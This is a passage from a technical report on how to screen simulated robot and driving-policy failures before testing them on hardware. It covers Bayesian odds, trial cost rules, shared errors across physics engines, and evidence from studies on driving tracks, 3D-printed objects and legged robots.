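On a task that paired real driving images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and about 24% of the scenes chosen were failures. That share fell to 14% when the researchers replaced the simulated results with an equal number of extra network predictions. On a motion-planning task, the correlation was only about 0.15 among likely failures, and the simulated results helped little. The method also favors scenes unlike those already tested. Without this preference, it found failures in at least 30% of the driving-image tests but covered a narrower range of scenes.

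For a single candidate, the method estimates the average risk of similar scenes. The adjustment makes that average less noisy but does not remove errors in the network's predictions. If nobody has run a costly test on anything like the candidate, the estimate may be wrong however many simulations support it.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) learns to predict whether two driving simulators will agree. If the predicted probability of agreement exceeds 80%, the scene is run only in the less detailed simulator, which takes less compute. Otherwise, it is run in the more detailed one. This method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone. However, when the researchers reran a sample of scenes that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one on an emergency-braking task and 16% on a highway task. A useful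 predictor of agreement can therefore still leave many failures untested.

### Turning test results into odds

The team can combine everything it knows about a candidate with Bayes' rule. For a test result *T*,

odds(real, given *T*) = odds(real) × P(*T* | real) / P(*T* | artifact)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often real failures and artifacts produce this result. In the running example, persistence multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and non-persistence multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, so one instance of non-persistence shifts the odds more than one instance of persistence.

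The table applies two such tests to the 100 candidates, 30 of which are real. It again assumes that the tests make errors independently.

| Results of the two tests | Odds, real to artifact | Probability that it is real | Candidates in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 27 to 7 | 79% | 31 |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 9 to 49 | 16% | 35 |
| Both disagree | 3 to 343 | 1% | 35 |

About five of the 35 disputed candidates are real. A screen that required both tests to agree would treat all 35 like the bottom group, although each disputed candidate is almost 18 times as likely to be real.

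The ratios differ between tests and types of failure. For example, extra mass did not stop PhysX from throwing the can from fixed positions, so the fact that an ejection still happens with extra mass is no evidence that it is real. A team with enough trials should estimate separate ratios for slips and ejections.

Teams can estimate these ratios from robot trials, but a few trials give only rough estimates. Suppose a team tries 20 candidates, chosen at random before screening, and six prove real. If five of the six real failures and four of the 14 artifacts had persisted, the estimated ratio is 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 7.2. With a base rate of 30%, a persistent candidate's chance of being real could then be anywhere from 34% to 75%. Sixty trials with the same proportions would narrow this range to between 43% and 68%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that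 manipulation evaluations often have only 10 to 60 hardware trials. That is enough to estimate a few ratios at most, not a separate one for every object and task.

### When a candidate deserves a trial

A candidate deserves a robot trial when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the failure is real, *V* is the value of confirming a real failure, and *C* is the cost of the trial, including the work of building the scene. A candidate on which both tests agree needs a value of only about 1.3 times the cost. A disputed candidate needs 6.4 times the cost, and one that both tests reject needs 115 times.

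Suppose that building a scene and running it ten times takes one hour of staff and robot time. If the predicted failure is a dropped sponge, finding out now might save two hours of later work. When the simulators disagree about that failure, the expected saving is 0.16 × 2, or about 0.3 hours, which is less than the trial takes, so the failure is not worth testing. If the arm instead hits a shelf of glassware, finding out might save 40 hours. The expected saving is then about six hours, so the disputed failure is worth testing even though it is probably an artifact. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction for driving, where false alarms may be tolerable but missed hazards can be catastrophic.

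If a real failure would cause damage costing *D*, the condition becomes *p* × (*V* − *D*) > *C*. The team can reduce *D* by replacing the glassware with plastic of the same shape and weight, as long as this does not change the failure.

A trial's value is also lower if it might miss a real failure. For an intermittent failure, the team should multiply *p* × *V* by the chance that the planned attempts will show it at least once. More attempts raise that chance but take longer. A trial is worth more if its result would also answer the same question for twelve similar candidates. If the budget does not cover every candidate that satisfies the rule, the team should start with those with the highest expected value per hour.

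### When the policy or task changes

The main objection to a learned screen is that it relies on past trials, which may not apply to a new policy, and a team may replace its policy within weeks. Badithela and colleagues found that the agreement between simulation and reality disappeared when they removed one starting position, even though the robot and policy were unchanged. A new policy or task could affect that agreement at least as much.

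A learned screen can even become outdated during a single search, because the optimizer moves toward scenes unlike those in the training data. In initial tests on the braking task, SimFusion's classifier recognized 97% of the scenes on which the simulators agreed, but during the search it recognized only 72%. In the highway task, the figure fell only from 76% to 74%. The researchers checked only ten scenes per task during the search, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

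Some of what a team learns from hardware trials is about the simulator and should still apply when the policy changes. For example, ejections from thin-walled baskets affected both policies that Zhou and colleagues tested on the basket tasks. A team that had learned to distrust these ejections could have applied that lesson to a new policy, at least until someone repaired the physics engine.

The base rate is more likely to change, because a better policy has fewer real failures while the simulator may produce as many artifacts as before. If the base rate falls from 30% to 10% and the ratios stay the same, two agreements imply a 50% probability that a failure is real, instead of 79%. A few trials on randomly chosen candidates can reveal this change. The ratios may also shift if the new policy performs badly in the second simulator. Rerunning the control scenes there would show this without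 robot time.

The team can then check its predictions against every trial. If ten independent candidates each have a 79% chance of being real, about eight should fail on the robot. Three or fewer would fail in only about one in a thousand such batches, so after a result like that, the team should stop relying on the old ratios and estimate them again. If it only suspects that the ratios have changed, it can move them closer to 1, for example by taking their square roots. With a base rate of 30%, two agreements would then raise the probability to 56% instead of 79%, so the old trials would still affect the order of testing but count for less.

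## Whether different simulators make the same mistakes

The voting table for several engines and the odds calculation for two tests both assumed that simulators err independently. Agreement between simulators is evidence that a failure is real only to the extent that this assumption holds. A failure that recurs in a second engine may be real, or both engines may contain the same error, and rerunning the scene cannot distinguish these cases.

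The strength of the evidence from a second agreement depends on how often an artifact that has persisted in one engine also persists in the next. In the running example, this happens 30% of the time, so a second agreement multiplies the odds that a failure is real by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If every artifact that persists in one engine also persists in the other, a second agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/1, slightly lowering them.

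### What simulators have in common

Physics engines start from the same idealized laws of contact, but each relaxes and solves them in its own way. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison by Le Lidec and colleagues, identifies three such laws. Under the Signorini condition, touching bodies can push each other apart but cannot pull on each other or overlap. Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. The maximum dissipation principle makes friction remove as much energy from sliding as it can.

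*CENIC* (2025), a paper on simulating contact, describes Coulomb's law of friction as a simple, widely used approximation. If a rubber fingertip grips better the longer it presses, a physics engine that uses only this law will miss the effect. Many real-time engines also treat bodies as infinitely stiff, so a plastic bottle keeps its shape in all of them even if a real gripper would dent it.

According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART belong to one family. All four replace the cone of possible friction forces with a pyramid, which biases friction toward the pyramid's corners. An object sliding diagonally across a table may therefore veer off course in each of them.

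When the team moves a scene between engines, it gives them more parts in common. Using the same convex pieces, masses and robot description avoids accidental differences, but it also copies any mistakes in them. If the pieces make a basket's opening 5 millimeters too narrow, the can may catch on the rim in every engine. Reusing the success check copies its errors too.

Simulators that load the same robot model share its errors, which can be serious. *Physical AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compared simulated joint movements with less than four minutes of data from a real humanoid's arms and hands. Eight of ten policies trained with the best-matching robot model transferred to real grasping, compared with none of those trained with the worst. Simulators also share errors when they use the same idealized motors, which respond instantly or have no friction in their gears.

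Two simulators with different names can run the same physics engine. Isaac Sim uses PhysX by default, but it can also run Newton, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*. Newton's solvers include a version of MuJoCo called MuJoCo Warp, and Isaac Lab's *Newton Physics Integration* focuses mainly on that solver. A team that finds a failure in MuJoCo and confirms it in Isaac Sim may have used nearly the same contact model twice. To avoid this, the team should record the solver as well as the simulator.

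Programming errors are more likely than modeling assumptions to be unique to one engine. Zhou and colleagues, for example, traced the false contacts to a single threshold in one release of PhysX. A second engine is therefore a good check for such errors, but a poor one for assumptions that both engines make.

### A shared cause in the worked example

Suppose the team requires each of the 100 candidates (30 real failures and 70 artifacts) to fail in two more engines. The middle column of the table repeats the earlier result for engines whose errors are independent. The right-hand column assumes that 30% of the artifacts come from a cause all engines share and so always persist, while the others still persist independently 30% of the time.

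| | Independent artifacts | 30% have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures passed | 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3 | 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3 |
| Shared artifacts passed | 0 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |
| Other artifacts passed | 70 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.3 | 49 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.4 |
| Reproduction rate on the robot | 24.3 / 30.6 = 79% | 24.3 / 49.7 = 49% |

Adding more engines would remove the last 4.4 artifacts but none of the 21 shared ones. Even if the screen discarded no real failures, the reproduction rate could not exceed 30/(30 + 21), or 59%. Because each engine discards some real failures, the rate peaks at just under 50% with three more engines and falls to 46% with five.

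The reproduction rate drops from 79% to 49% partly because each engine now passes 51% of the artifacts instead of 30%. To isolate the effect of shared errors, suppose that each engine still passes 21 of the 70 artifacts. After one engine, the reproduction rate is 56%. If the second engine's errors are independent, it removes most of the 21 and raises the rate to 79%. If it passes the same 21, it removes no artifacts but still loses some real failures, and the rate falls to 54%. A team that compared each engine separately with the robot would get the same results in both cases, so it has to check whether the engines pass the same artifacts.

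### Engines compared with real impacts

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three physics engines with recordings of 550 real tosses of a 10-centimeter-wide acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Each simulated toss began with the real cube's recorded position and velocity. The researchers tuned friction, stiffness and damping separately in each engine to match the recordings as closely as possible.

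| Engine | Average position error, as a share of cube width | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

All three engines reproduced a large share of the tosses well, but they all did badly on several of the same ones, even though they use different contact methods. These tosses often involved friction as an edge or corner of the cube struck the table, although the researchers found no property that clearly set them apart from the rest.

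In both Drake and Bullet, the simulated cube also bounced less than the real one, and occasionally it slid instead of bouncing and came to rest on a different face. If a task required a particular face to end up on top, both engines could produce the same false failure.

Other errors probably differ between the engines. A tilt test measured the real friction coefficient as 0.18, which is higher than the best-fitting value for Drake and lower than those for the other two engines. If a team entered 0.18 in every engine, the cube would probably slide too little in Drake and too far in Bullet. A vote could expose such opposite errors.

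The researchers also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both engines captured the main motion of landing. But when the robot landed on the rear of its feet, its pelvis twisted too sharply in both simulations, and no contact parameters gave a good match. Acosta and colleagues suggest that point contact caused this, because a point cannot resist twisting as the real foot's contact area can. A screen that varied the contact parameters and then switched between these two engines would have reproduced the error throughout, though Drake's pressure-field model might have revealed it.

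In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) fitted six contact models to recorded impacts and estimated the best performance that any rigid-body model could achieve on that task. Switching from one rigid-body model to another cannot remove any error that remains at that limit.

### Separately written programs that fail together

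Programming errors in the major physics engines may not be independent, even though different teams write them. Software engineers once assumed this kind of independence for safety systems when they proposed having several teams write the same program and using whichever result most versions produced.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs by students at two universities, who worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

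Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on fewer than 130. One program failed on 323 tests. A program from the other university failed on all 323, though it failed on only 0.09% of tests overall.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically valid, but it gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers to the same mistakes.

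The experiment used short programs (327 to 1,004 lines), and the researchers caution that the result may not apply to other software. Physics engines also probably differ from each other more than these programs did, because their developers choose different methods instead of following one specification. But some contact problems are probably difficult for any engine. PhysX and MuJoCo can both report deep overlaps that do not exist, and all three engines in the cube experiment had trouble with edges and corners.

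Butler and Finelli later argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could show that different versions of a program fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Independence is easier to test in screening, because simulator artifacts are common enough for a few dozen robot trials to be informative.

### Disagreement between two driving simulators

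Simulators can also differ so much that few of their errors could be the same. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian detector in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search in each one produced 400 scenarios in which a car hit or nearly hit someone crossing a straight road. They called a scenario unsafe if the detector also missed the pedestrian. They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

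| Original result | Scenarios | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Safe in PreScan | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Unsafe in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Safe in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 |

Of the scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan, 151 were safe in Pro-SiVIC. If each scenario has one correct outcome, at least one simulator must be wrong about each of these, so the two do not share all their errors. An artifact that both simulators produce would appear as a failure in both, so shared artifacts could account for at most 34% of PreScan's failures and 90% of Pro-SiVIC's. The 90% limit rules out very little. The study did not use a physical car, so it cannot show how many of the failures found in both simulators were real.

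PreScan reproduced Pro-SiVIC's results better than Pro-SiVIC reproduced PreScan's. Pro-SiVIC's unsafe scenarios usually remained unsafe in PreScan and its safe ones always remained safe, so PreScan was not simply failing everything. In the other direction, scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan were only slightly more likely to be unsafe in Pro-SiVIC than scenarios that were safe in PreScan. A team should therefore measure agreement in the direction it plans to screen, and include scenes that the policy handled successfully.

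Some of the disagreement may come from moving the software to Pro-SiVIC. The move required a two-month research visit, and the detector still failed to receive about 20% of the simulator's messages. The researchers reduced this problem by running each scenario 20 times and using the most common result. The two simulators' default pedestrians also looked and ran differently. In 106 of the 151 scenarios that became safe, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, which suggests that differences in movement mattered as well as differences in detection.

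Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and advise against guiding a search with measurements that depend heavily on one simulator's sensor model. The estimated time to collision, which came from such a model, differed more between the simulators than the distances did.

### When the policy fails at everything

Two simulators can agree for a reason unrelated to physics if the policy cannot work in one of them. Kim's example shows how misleading this agreement can be. Kim further trained GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on LIBERO's own demonstrations. The resulting policy almost always succeeded in LIBERO but failed in all 68 Isaac Sim scenarios, where it closed the gripper without touching the object.

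Control scenes would have revealed the fault, because the policy also failed the 20 of 68 scenarios that were ordinary, with standard objects and lighting or a central placement. Requiring the same type of failure at the same stage would not have solved the problem, because if the original candidate was also a missed grasp, every one of these runs would have counted as agreement.

The result is weak evidence about physics engines. Kim describes the two tests as otherwise identical, but later lists differences in object meshes, table shapes, layouts and cameras. The model takes images from a front camera and a wrist camera, while Kim's description of the Isaac Sim setup has one screen-capture camera. Kim also ran Isaac Sim with Newton but doesn't name the solver. If it was the MuJoCo solver, the physics may have changed very little.

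Six other vision-language-action models also failed all 68 scenarios. A scripted controller completed them all, so the tasks were possible, but it probably receives the objects' positions directly. Its success therefore does not show that the images or the conversion of the models' commands worked properly. The paper is a single-author preprint with no hardware trials. It shows that a policy can fail completely after a change of simulator, but not how often this happens or why.

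A partial failure would also weaken the screen. The table uses the earlier example, in which one additional engine normally reproduces 90% of real failures and 30% of artifacts. It adds random failures at the rate seen in the control scenes, each assumed to look like the failure under test.

| Failure rate in control scenes | Real failures passed | Artifacts passed | Reproduction rate on the robot |
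|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.0 | 21.0 | 56% |
| 20% | 27.6 | 30.8 | 47% |
| 50% | 28.5 | 45.5 | 39% |
| 100% | 30.0 | 70.0 | 30% |

If the policy fails in every simulated trial, every candidate failure passes the screen. Adding another simulator whose images are equally unfamiliar to the policy would not help, because the policy could miss the object there for the same reason. The two simulators would then agree even if their physics engines had no errors in common.

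The team should therefore count a simulator's result only if the policy succeeds in that simulator's control scenes. The team could require at least 16 successes in 20 control scenes that use the same robot, cameras and kind of task as the candidate. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would pass 96% of the time, compared with 5% for a policy with a true success rate of 60%.

### An experiment that would settle the question

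To measure how often simulators make the same mistakes, researchers would need to run the same policy on the same scenes in at least two simulators and on the robot. They should choose the candidates at random before any screening and record each scene's results together. Among the candidates that the robot completes, they could count how many fail in each further simulator and how many fail in both.

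Suppose the researchers test 60 simulated failures on the robot and it completes the task in 42 of them, so those 42 are artifacts. If two further engines each reproduce 30% of the artifacts independently, about four should persist in both. If both engines reproduce the same 30%, about 13 should. A sample of this size is large enough to show that difference. Ten robot trials per candidate would take about 11 hours at RoboDojo's pace, plus the work of building 60 scenes. The researchers should also report slips, collisions and ejections separately, since engines may share only some kinds of error.

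Several studies contain parts of this experiment. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four matched settings, in one simulator and on a real Franka arm. Each policy ran 30 times per setting in simulation and 30 times on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for safety violation rates. Some unsafe behavior, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, appeared both in simulation and on the robot. Repeating the tests in a second simulator would show whether the two simulators misjudge the same conditions.

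*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared simulators against the same hardware tasks. On a rope-routing task, Isaac Lab's success rates correlated at 0.24 with the real ones. The researchers' own simulator reached 0.83 even without its usual physics tuning. These correlations describe how well each simulator tracks average performance, so they do not show whether the two simulators fail in the same scenes.

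*Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replayed recorded interactions in MuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp and PhysX with fixed parameters. The results depended on the object parameters and on how each engine represented contact. Since MuJoCo Warp is a version of MuJoCo, agreement between those two would be weak evidence that a result is correct.

Researchers could start without a robot, because the cube-toss recordings are public. They could calculate each engine's error on every toss and measure how strongly the errors correlate between engines. This would cover only impacts of one rigid object, but it would measure the correlation for three engines that teams might use in a screen.

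## How much screening raises the rate of physical reproduction

To measure how much a screen helps, researchers would have to run it on a pool of candidate failures and then try every candidate on the robot, including the ones the screen rejected. They could then compare the reproduction rate among the candidates that passed with the rate for the whole pool. None of the hardware studies in this section made that comparison. They tested simulated failures on a car, several robot arms and a four-legged robot, but not on a humanoid. Their results show that simulated failures can also occur on physical hardware, but not that failures that pass a screen are more likely to do so.

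The reproduction rates with and without screening have to come from the same pool of candidates because the base rate depends on the policy, the task and the simulator. If one team screens its candidates and reproduces 80% of them, and another reproduces 50% without screening, the first team may just have had a task that was easier to simulate.

Testing 60 randomly chosen candidates on the robot, as proposed for measuring shared mistakes, would also provide this comparison. With the running example's numbers, 18 of the 60 would be real, and the screen would pass about 29 candidates, 16 of them real. The reproduction rate would be 55% among the candidates that passed, 30% in the whole pool and 6% among the rejected ones. This would be strong evidence that the screen works, although the 95% interval for the 55% rate would run from 38% to 72%.

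### Simulated driving failures on a test track

The clearest comparison of how simulated failures and simulated successes turn out on hardware comes from driving. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studied a self-driving car that turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

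The researchers chose seven of these tests and repeated them with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a test facility they had also modeled in the simulator.

| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as five of eight against one of 15 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulator therefore helped find dangerous scenes, though the eight runs cover only two of them.

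Five of the eight runs were unsafe, but a physical reproduction rate counts candidates rather than runs. Both candidates had at least one unsafe run, so if one unsafe run is enough, the rate is two out of two. If a candidate must fail in at least 60% of its runs, the rate is one out of two, because one candidate was unsafe in only two of its four runs.

The count could fall further if a failure had to have the same cause on the track as in simulation. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to find out what had gone wrong. In the collision, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same test, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and going ahead. Both runs broke the same distance rule for different reasons, so at most one can match the cause of the original simulated failure.

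The researchers' choice of tests resembled one part of a screen, because they took both unsafe tests from the main cluster of simulated failures, where similar timings also led to unsafe runs. A failure in such a cluster should still occur despite small errors in staging, much as a persistent failure still occurs when friction changes. But the researchers did not try any isolated failures on the track, so the result cannot be attributed to choosing from a cluster. They also passed over some unsafe tests because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. They suggest, but did not test, that results which vary less between identical simulations are more likely to recur on the track. If so, that would support rerunning each candidate unchanged.

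The three safe runs of the unsafe tests do not prove that the simulator was wrong, because an operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and small timing errors may have changed the outcome. In five runs of one marginal test, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters.

A team can check for such errors by measuring what happened on hardware and simulating it again. Fremont and colleagues did this for four track runs, using the pedestrian's actual timing and simulating each run five times. The simulated and real paths overlapped considerably, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not fully model the slight uphill slope. If a candidate failure does not recur on the robot, the team should simulate the scene as the operator built it before calling the failure an artifact. If the robot also succeeds in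 that simulation, the staging was probably at fault.

### Printed objects and a walking robot

Goel and colleagues ran more hardware trials for each candidate. Besides the two deformed USB plugs, they printed a deformed mustard bottle and a deformed screwdriver for a second robot arm to grasp. They varied the starting position in every trial.

| Object | Failures with the normal shape | Failures with the deformed shape |
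|---|---|---|
| Plug, first deformed shape | 4 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Plug, second deformed shape | 4 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Mustard bottle | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Screwdriver | 2 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

All four deformed shapes caused many more failures than the normal ones. Failure rates in simulation were also close to those on the robot. With the first deformed plug, the policy failed in 75% of simulated attempts and 78% of attempts on the robot. With the second, it failed in 55% of simulated attempts and 45% on the robot.

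As a screen would, the search scored every shape over a batch of simulations with random starting positions, so a single unlucky start could not give a shape a bad score. The researchers used only one simulator, Isaac Gym, and did not inspect the contacts. They did not print any shapes that had failed from only a few starting positions, so their results do not show whether averaging over starts raised the reproduction rate.

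Goel and colleagues also printed the plugs from the same convex pieces that represent them in the simulator. This removed a common source of artifacts, the mismatch between a real object and its simulated shape. It was a sensible way to test the policy's response to a shape, but a team cannot do it for a basket that its customer already owns, so the reproduction rate for ordinary objects could be lower. Goel and colleagues caution that failures may not carry over in the same way for all tasks and objects.

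Disturbances that exist only in software are even easier to reproduce. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to make a four-legged robot fall by sending it awkward movement commands and adding errors to its estimate of its own orientation. They limited the size of these disturbances and how quickly they could change. The robot ran a strong controller that a team had used in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in real underground environments.

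When the orientation errors could reach 3 degrees, the robot fell in simulation. The real robot also lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test before it hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality. The simulator therefore predicted both the failure and that the smaller errors would not cause it. The 3-degree limit was realistic, since motion capture had shown errors of almost that size while the robot walked on a flat floor.

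Shi and colleagues left pushes out of the hardware test because they could not reproduce simulated forces accurately on the robot. The matching result therefore covers only disturbances they could copy exactly. It also comes from one attack demonstrated at two strengths, which is too little to estimate a reproduction rate. Limiting the attack to plausible errors is similar to setting realistic ranges in a screen, but the researchers did not compare limited and unlimited attacks on the robot.

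Both studies provide further evidence that the simulated failures had real causes. Goel and colleagues trained the plug policy further in simulation on each deformed shape, then tested it on the robot without additional real-world training. Success rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first shape and from 55% to 82.5% on the second. Shi and colleagues trained their controller against simulated attacks, and the real robot then withstood new attacks with errors of up to 5 degrees. If the original failures had been artifacts of simulation, training on them would probably not have helped so much on hardware. But neither study compared this with an equal amount of ordinary extra training, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training itself.

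### Equal averages can hide different failures

A simulator can predict how often a policy fails without predicting how it fails. *MANIGUARD* illustrates this with two tasks on a real arm. In the clutter task, the robot must retrieve an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the cabinet task, it must open a drawer without knocking over objects in the way. The researchers tested three policies, first in a fixed scene and then in scenes where they had recolored the target or moved the objects. Each row of the table combines the three policies' results from 90 simulated and 90 real runs.

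| Setting | Task failures: simulated | Task failures: real | Safety violations: simulated | Safety violations: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, fixed scene | 33 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed scenes | 49 | 41 | 0 | 53 |
| Cabinet, fixed scene | 67 | 65 | 27 | 29 |
| Cabinet, changed scenes | 80 | 80 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 229 | 226 | 46 | 123 |

The number of task failures was almost the same in simulation and on hardware, but the robot violated the safety rules more than two and a half times as often on hardware as in simulation. In the changed clutter scenes, all 49 simulated failures were harmless, since the robot did not drop or topple anything. On hardware, 25 of the 41 failures included a safety violation, and so did 28 successful runs.

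Even in the fixed cabinet scene, the numbers of violations in simulation and on the robot match closely only when averaged across the three policies. The policies had 6, 9 and 12 violations in simulation, compared with 4, 4 and 21 on the robot. In the changed cabinet scenes, the policy with the most violations in simulation had the fewest on the robot.

These differences may not all come from the physics. An automatic monitor scored the simulated runs and an operator scored the real ones, and the researchers matched the scenes only approximately. They also did not pair individual runs, so the totals do not show which failures recurred.

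The fixed scenes allow a rough count of candidates, because each policy attempted the same scene 30 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. Suppose a candidate is any combination of policy and scene that fails in at least 60% of simulated runs. Three of the six combinations met this threshold, with 20, 21 and 29 failures. On the robot, the same three failed 26, 22 and 29 times, so all three candidates recurred. The other three combinations failed in less than 60% of runs both in simulation and on the robot.

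This result provides little evidence about failures that a search discovers. A policy that is bad at opening drawers will usually fail to open one in any reasonable simulator. Screening is meant for scenes in which a generally capable policy fails, and *MANIGUARD* did not search for such scenes. The simulated and real failures also match less closely when compared by type. For the policy that failed the drawer task 29 times in each setting, 12 of the simulated failures included a safety violation, compared with 21 of the real ones.

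A simulator would be more useful for screening if it could predict where a policy fails as well as how often. *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), World Labs' account of its own technology, claims that simulation can do both. World Labs tested policies for a two-armed robot that passes a cube from one hand to the other, running 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training). Half of the trials placed the cube outside the area used in training. World Labs reports that the simulations ranked the policies correctly and showed regions of success and failure similar to those in the real trials.

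World Labs supports this with charts and matching videos of a near failure and a failure, but doesn't count how many simulated failures recurred on the real robot. Two maps can look similar overall and still disagree near the edge of a failure region, where many candidates are likely to lie. The company could resolve this by listing the cube positions where it tested the real robot and the simulated failure rate at each. It also recommends simulation mainly for choosing which checkpoints to test on hardware. A team can make that choice well from average success rates, without knowing whether any particular failure would occur on the real robot.

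Some searches for robot failures avoid physics simulation almost entirely, so they cannot provide a reproduction rate for simulated contacts. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses a limited set of labeled successes and failures to train a network that maps similar scenes close together. A second network then searches this map for likely failures without running the robot policy at each step. Across simulated benchmarks and a physical arm, *RoboMD* found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods based on vision-language models. That figure does not measure how many simulated failures recur on the arm.

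*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) instead edits real camera images, for example by changing the background or adding a trash can, and uses them to predict how the policy's performance will drop. This could help with the rendering step of a screen, because the images start as photographs from the robot. It would not help with a failure that depends on friction or an incorrectly computed contact.

### How much room a screen has

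The two track tests and four printed shapes are the best available evidence about candidates that had not gone through a full screen. All six failed on hardware, in 45% to 78% of their runs. Under the lenient rule they all counted as real, so a screen could only have discarded real failures. If these six were typical, a screen would have little to improve.

The six candidates are probably not typical. Researchers choose candidates that they can build and that look convincing, and a study in which nothing recurred on the robot would be harder to publish. If the six were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of candidates that recur on the robot would start at 54%. Because researchers selected them, the share in an ordinary search could be much lower.

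The turtle and baseball that Athalye and colleagues printed came from a search that did require persistence, and they failed only slightly more often than the other six candidates. However, misclassifying a photograph is too unlike dropping a bottle for this comparison to mean much.

The base rate also varies widely between tasks. Zhou and colleagues' repair of PhysX removed most of one policy's failures on tasks with thin-walled containers but made no visible difference on 39 other tasks. All of these episodes were simulated, so they do not give a physical reproduction rate, but they suggest that screening could help a great deal with thin-walled containers and very little with many other objects.

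The next table shows how much the base rate matters. It starts with 100 candidates and uses the running example's pass rates of 90% for real failures and 30% for artifacts.

| Real failures before screening | Candidates tried on the robot | Reproduction rate after screening | Artifacts rejected | Real failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 25% | 63 | 1 |
| 30 | 48 | 56% | 49 | 3 |
| 60 | 66 | 82% | 28 | 6 |
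| 90 | 84 | 96% | 7 | 9 |

The screen is equally accurate in every row, but it is less useful when the base rate is high. At a base rate of 10%, it avoids 64 hardware tests and rejects one real failure. At 90%, it avoids only 16 tests, and more than half of the candidates it rejects are real failures. The reproduction rate still rises from 90% to 96%, so a team that looked only at this rate would think the screen had helped.

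The value of those savings depends on how much work each test takes. At the driving track, about eight people spent half a day on setup and another half day on around 25 runs. If all eight stayed for the runs, testing one candidate four times took about five person-hours, not counting setup. At that pace, screening would save about 330 person-hours in the first row and 80 in the last. Saving 80 person-hours might not justify missing nine real failures, especially if any of them could injure someone.

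A team should therefore estimate its base rate before it invests in a full screen. It could try 20 randomly chosen candidates on the robot for each kind of task. If 18 prove real, the base rate is probably between 70% and 97%, and the team may do better to try candidates without screening them. If only three prove real, the base rate is probably between 5% and 36%, and a screen as accurate as the one in the example would avoid at least about half of the remaining trials.

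## Which real failures screening discards

A rule that requires failure in every simulator discards real failures that the least capable simulator can't represent. Suppose a gripper squeezes a thin plastic bottle, the wall buckles and the bottle slips out. A simulator with deformable objects can reproduce this, but in one with only rigid objects, the bottle keeps its shape and the policy succeeds. That success is enough for the rule to reject the failure, even though it occurs only because the rigid simulator can't model buckling.

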